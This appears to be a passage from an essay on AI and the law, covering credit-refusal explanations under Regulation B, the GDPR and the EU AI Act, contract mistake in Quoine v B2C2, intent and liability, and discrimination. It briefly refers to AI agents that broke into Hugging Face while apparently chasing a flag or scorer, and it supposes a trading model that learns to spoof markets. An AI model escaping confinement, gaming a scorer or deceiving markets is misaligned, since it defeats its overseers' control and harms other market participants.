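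The last step can introduce another mistake. "Excessive obligations in relation to income", another phrase from the sample form, describes a comparison between two figures. It would suit a lender that refuses only people who have both a low income and high debt, but it would mislead an applicant to a lender that refuses anyone with high debt, whatever their income. SHAP can give the two lenders identical attributions. Under Appendix C of Regulation B, which contains the form, lenders can't just tick the closest phrase if it isn't the factor they used.

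The CFPB also worried that explanation methods only approximate a model and that lenders may be unable to check the approximation. This is a fairer objection to LIME than to SHAP, but whichever method a lender uses, it should check each reason code by changing the factor the code names and running the model again. Regulation B doesn't require the lender to share the result.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

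An applicant in the European Union can ask for more. In the leading case, which heise online's *ECJ* summarises, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month on the basis of an automated credit check. The agency now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria had carried out the check, and she asked it to explain.

Her claim rested on Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. That article entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. According to the Court of Justice of the EU, an Austrian court had found that the agency had neither given her this information nor adequately explained why it couldn't. The court responsible for enforcing that finding asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to do.

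In February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency had to explain to an applicant the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. She had to be able to understand which of her data the program had used and how. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* notes that a complex formula or a list of every step wouldn't be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the applicant's interests against the company's.

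The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to running the model again with the changed data and sharing the result. The woman with the loan could learn from this whether paying off her debt would help, which she couldn't learn from reason codes for income and debt.

The Court refers to principles "actually applied", so the agency has to explain how its program turned her data into a score. It doesn't have to argue that this was a sensible way to judge her or disclose why it went into the business. The GDPR therefore requires the agency to give the causes of the score, and enough of the rule connecting them to the score for her to follow it. The grounds for the decision matter if she contests it, as Article 22 allows, because to win she would have to argue that the score was wrong or unfair.

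Article 15(1)(h) applies to decisions made solely by automated means. In a 2023 case about the German agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it draws strongly on it, so the article can apply to an agency that only supplies scores. The law could change again. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reports that proposed amendments to the GDPR were still before the European Parliament in August 2026.

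### A right that nobody can use yet

The EU's AI Act adds a second right, which also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of an AI system. The right, set out in *Article 86*, published by the European Commission, applies to most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk in Annex III, including assessing creditworthiness. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can require the organisation using the system to explain the system's role in the decision and the "main elements of the decision taken".

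Article 86 covers both the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The system's role is a causal matter, but the main elements could also include the decision-maker's reasons. Suppose a loan officer sees a low score, worries that the applicant's job is insecure, and refuses the loan. Because she acted partly on that worry, an explanation that left it out would seem to omit a main element of her decision. Article 86 therefore comes closer than the GDPR or Regulation B to requiring an explanation of reasons, and it places that duty on the lender, not the program. But a lender might argue that listing the factors in the score is enough, and a court will eventually have to decide.

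BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, argues for a broad reading of the right to explanation in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It thinks people should learn the AI system's purpose, the data it used and how it reached the outcome, in enough detail to recognise a breach of their rights. The system's purpose is the lender's intention in using it, which neither Regulation B nor the Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires lenders to disclose. This reading is not settled law, and BEUC is campaigning for official guidelines that would adopt it.

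Article 86 is formally in force, but a refused applicant can't use it before December 2027. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, the date a consumer manual from the Austrian Social Ministry (2025) gave for Article 86. But in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the date those rules will apply to the uses in Annex III. Until they do, no system counts as high-risk, according to a Council of the EU presentation made while the postponement was still a proposal.

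She may have to wait longer, because the amended Act (marked-up text in Osborne Clarke, 2026) covers high-risk systems already in use on that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make theirs comply, but a private lender that installs a scoring program in 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design might avoid the duty for years. Article 86 also does not apply where another EU law already provides the same right, so she would normally rely on the GDPR for a refusal made without human involvement.

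### Ten bitcoin for one ether

Regulation B, the GDPR and Article 86 can apply without proof of what a person was thinking. Contract law sometimes requires such proof, as the Singapore Court of Appeal found in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a dispute between two companies whose computers had traded with each other.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, where B2C2 traded using a program that its director, Maxime Boonen, had largely designed. In April 2017, an oversight at Quoine cut its exchange off from outside prices, and most of the usual offers disappeared. The exchange's software calculated that two customers could no longer cover their loans, and started buying the currency ether on their behalf at whatever price was available. It bought from B2C2, whose program was offering to sell one ether for 10 bitcoin, about 250 times the going rate. Boonen had written that price into the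 program for times when it lacked market data. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake. A contract can fail for mistake if one side was mistaken about its terms and the other side knew of the mistake. But no person at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, and the program had no knowledge in the relevant sense. The trial judge had compared such programs to a kitchen blender that saves a cook from mixing by hand.

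The majority in the Court of Appeal looked at what Boonen knew. His program was deterministic, meaning that it always did the same thing with the same inputs, so its behaviour followed from what he had written. They asked whether, at any time from writing the program until the trades, he had known that an offer at that price would only ever be accepted by mistake, and whether he had meant to take advantage of it. The evidence was that he had set the price to protect B2C2, so Quoine lost this part of the case. The majority also held that the two customers were mistaken about how the exchange worked, not about the price. They had assumed that it would never sell them out at such a price.

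Jonathan Mance, a former British judge, dissented. He thought it made little sense to look only at what a programmer had in mind beforehand, and would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's method suits Boonen's program because he chose the price of 10 bitcoin, and someone could ask him why. If B2C2 had instead trained a model on years of trading data, the model might have offered the same price without anyone having considered it. A court could then examine the programmer's state of mind thoroughly and correctly find that he had no thoughts about that price. The trial judge anticipated this problem and left open how the law should treat systems that could be said to have minds of their own.

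### When nobody had the intention

In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, Bathaee (2018) argues that black-box systems threaten tests of intent throughout the law. Courts rarely have direct access to what someone intended, so they infer it from what the person did in light of what she knew. If a model's designers can't tell how it reaches its decisions, those decisions are poor evidence of what the designers intended.

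The American ban on spoofing shows how hard it can be to apply a legal test of intent to an AI system. Spoofing means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone can accept it, which gives a false impression of demand. Honest traders also cancel orders all the time, so only the intent makes the order illegal. Suppose a firm trains a model only to make money, and the model starts placing large orders and withdrawing them. The firm never asked for this and may not have noticed. The log would contain much the same orders and cancellations if the model were reacting to new prices.

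Regulators who suspect spoofing by a trading firm could run its model in a simulated market and see whether it still places the orders when it can't cancel them. Bathaee distinguishes strong black boxes, whose workings nobody can reconstruct, from weak ones, which experts can probe to get a rough ranking of the factors that matter. But even a perfect experiment would show only what the model was doing. The firm's managers wouldn't have intended to spoof merely because their model behaved as if it did.

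Bathaee rejects strict liability for everything an AI system does, because he thinks it would especially discourage smaller firms. He proposes a sliding scale instead. If people closely supervise a transparent system, the usual tests of intent and causation still work. The less transparent the system and the less supervision it gets, the more courts should relax those tests and ask whether its owners were careless in using it.

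In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) start from the view that AI programs have no intentions, and point out that the law already has ways to assign responsibility without them. It can hold people to an objective standard, such as what a reasonable driver would have done, regardless of what they were thinking. It can also hold employers liable for harm that their employees do at work. They want courts to treat an AI system as a risky agent that someone has chosen to use, and to ask whether the people who designed and deployed it took reasonable care.

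Ayres and Balkin use defamation as an example. In American law, a politician who sues over a false statement has to prove that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. If a chatbot invents a criminal conviction for her, they think it is hopeless to look for what the chatbot knew. A court can still ask whether the company took reasonable steps to make such inventions rare and responded when people reported them. Ayres and Balkin add that nobody should be held to a lower standard of care because they replaced a human agent with a program. This is surely right, since otherwise a firm could escape liability by automating the jobs in which employees might do wrong on purpose.

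The proposal doesn't depend on the premise that AI systems have no intentions, which some philosophers would dispute, particularly for agents like those that broke into Hugging Face. A court using an objective standard would look at how OpenAI had confined those agents and how quickly it noticed the break-in, regardless of whether they were trying to get the flag or the scorer.

An objective standard has a drawback, because the law uses intent to judge how serious a wrong is as well as to detect it. A firm that carelessly trains a spoofing model does the same damage as one that deliberately orders such a model, but the second firm deserves a heavier penalty. Courts should therefore keep looking for intent among the people involved, and use the objective standard when there is none or nobody can prove it.

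### Heavy weight on a postcode

Discrimination law demands both reasons and intent from the same program. Suppose an attribution shows that a lender's model gives heavy weight to race, or to postcodes that closely track race. Whether this is evidence of discriminatory intent depends on how the model came to use that weight and on how the country's law defines discrimination.

The law does not always require intent. A British council let pensioners swim free at a time when women could draw a state pension at 60 and men at 65. Mr James, who was 61, had to pay, while his wife, also 61, got in free. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the House of Lords held that this was direct discrimination, because he would have swum free but for his sex. The council's motive, which was only to help pensioners, made no difference. A test like this is about causes, so an experiment that changes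 an applicant's sex and reruns the model would be very good evidence.

American law is more concerned with purpose. Massachusetts once gave military veterans priority for state jobs, and its lawmakers knew this heavily favoured men. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that their knowledge wasn't enough to prove a discriminatory purpose. They must have chosen the policy at least partly "because of" its effect on women, not merely "in spite of" it. Anscombe's man at the pump, who didn't care that the water was poisoned, would have had a defence under this rule. *Feeney* concerned the Constitution, but American courts often draw a similar line under discrimination statutes.

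A lender that knowingly makes race an input to its model has no such defence. It has decided to treat applicants differently by race, and American courts don't usually require any hostility besides. With postcodes, three situations could lie behind the same heavy weight:

- A manager added postcodes because they track race. The intent is the manager's, and the model is how he carries it out.
- Training produced the weight and nobody noticed. The model treats neighbourhoods differently, but no one at the lender intended it to.
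- An audit revealed the pattern, and the managers kept the model because it was profitable. They now know about the effect, which under *Feeney* falls short of intending it.

An attribution can't distinguish these three cases, because the model may be identical in all of them. The evidence has to come from the lender's emails, meetings and choices. The question that Ward and colleagues ask about machines also works well for managers: would they still have wanted to use postcodes if postcodes had stopped tracking race? If an engineer offers them an equally accurate and cheap model that doesn't use postcodes, and they turn it down, profit no longer explains their choice. It is then much more reasonable to infer that they wanted the effect on race.

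A low weight on one input that tracks race doesn't clear a lender either, because the effect may be spread across several such inputs. Applicants in the second situation would have no claim if the law recognised only intent, so some discrimination laws also allow claims based on unequal effects, known in America as disparate impact. A lender can answer such a claim by showing that it had a good enough business reason. These claims concern outcomes and the lender's justification, so nobody has to identify whose intent was behind the decision.

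### Whether people have a right to an explanation

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) makes the best-known case that the law ought to give people explanations. She bases the right on an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, meaning people's ability to stand up for their own interests within institutions that have power over them. This includes planning how to get a better decision in the future, as well as correcting errors and holding someone responsible for past decisions. People can't do these things without knowing the rules, so Vredenburgh thinks they are owed an account of the rules that produced a decision and of what is supposed to justify those rules.

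The woman's loan fits this argument. If she knew that the lender refuses only people with both a low income and high debt, she could pay off the debt and apply again. If she also knew that the lender counts income because low earners miss more payments, she could point to her new job.

Taylor replies that people who want explanations expect too much of automated systems. They want to know whether someone treated them with respect or weighed their case fairly, but in Taylor's view, looking for the system's reasons means treating it as a rational being that had some. Taylor prefers to judge automated decisions by their outcomes. Regulators can check how often a program is wrong and whether its mistakes fall mainly on one group without explaining any individual refusal. Babic and Cohen's proposal to justify decisions without explaining them is attractive for a similar reason.

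We need outcomes to detect a pattern, but they won't help a woman whose income somebody mistyped. The program could be accurate and fair across a million applicants and still refuse her because of a missing zero. Taylor could answer that the woman needs only a right to check her data. That would work for a form with ten boxes, but it would be little use with a model that draws on thousands of details about her, unless someone told her which ones mattered.

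A "right to an explanation" can mean several things, and Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No Right to an Explanation* that people have no such right in most cases, for most kinds of explanation. Their view is convincing when the stakes are low, since nobody is wronged if a music service can't explain why it suggested a song. Requiring explanations can also do harm, because some lenders would have to give up a more accurate model to provide them, and would then refuse some people who would have repaid. But these are objections to a right that covers every decision. Decisions about credit, jobs and housing are different because so much depends on them, and because applicants can often act on an explanation. American and European laws are already limited in roughly this way.

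Taylor's objection is also much weaker if people ask the lender for reasons. The lender's managers are rational beings, and they chose to use the program. They can be required to disclose which factors counted, what would have changed the result and why they think it right to lend on that basis. Regulation B covers only the factors and deliberately leaves out the justification. If a lender had to justify using the age of a car, its managers might be able to say only that people with old cars default more often. That would at least be the reason they were acting on, and the applicant could argue about whether it was good enough.
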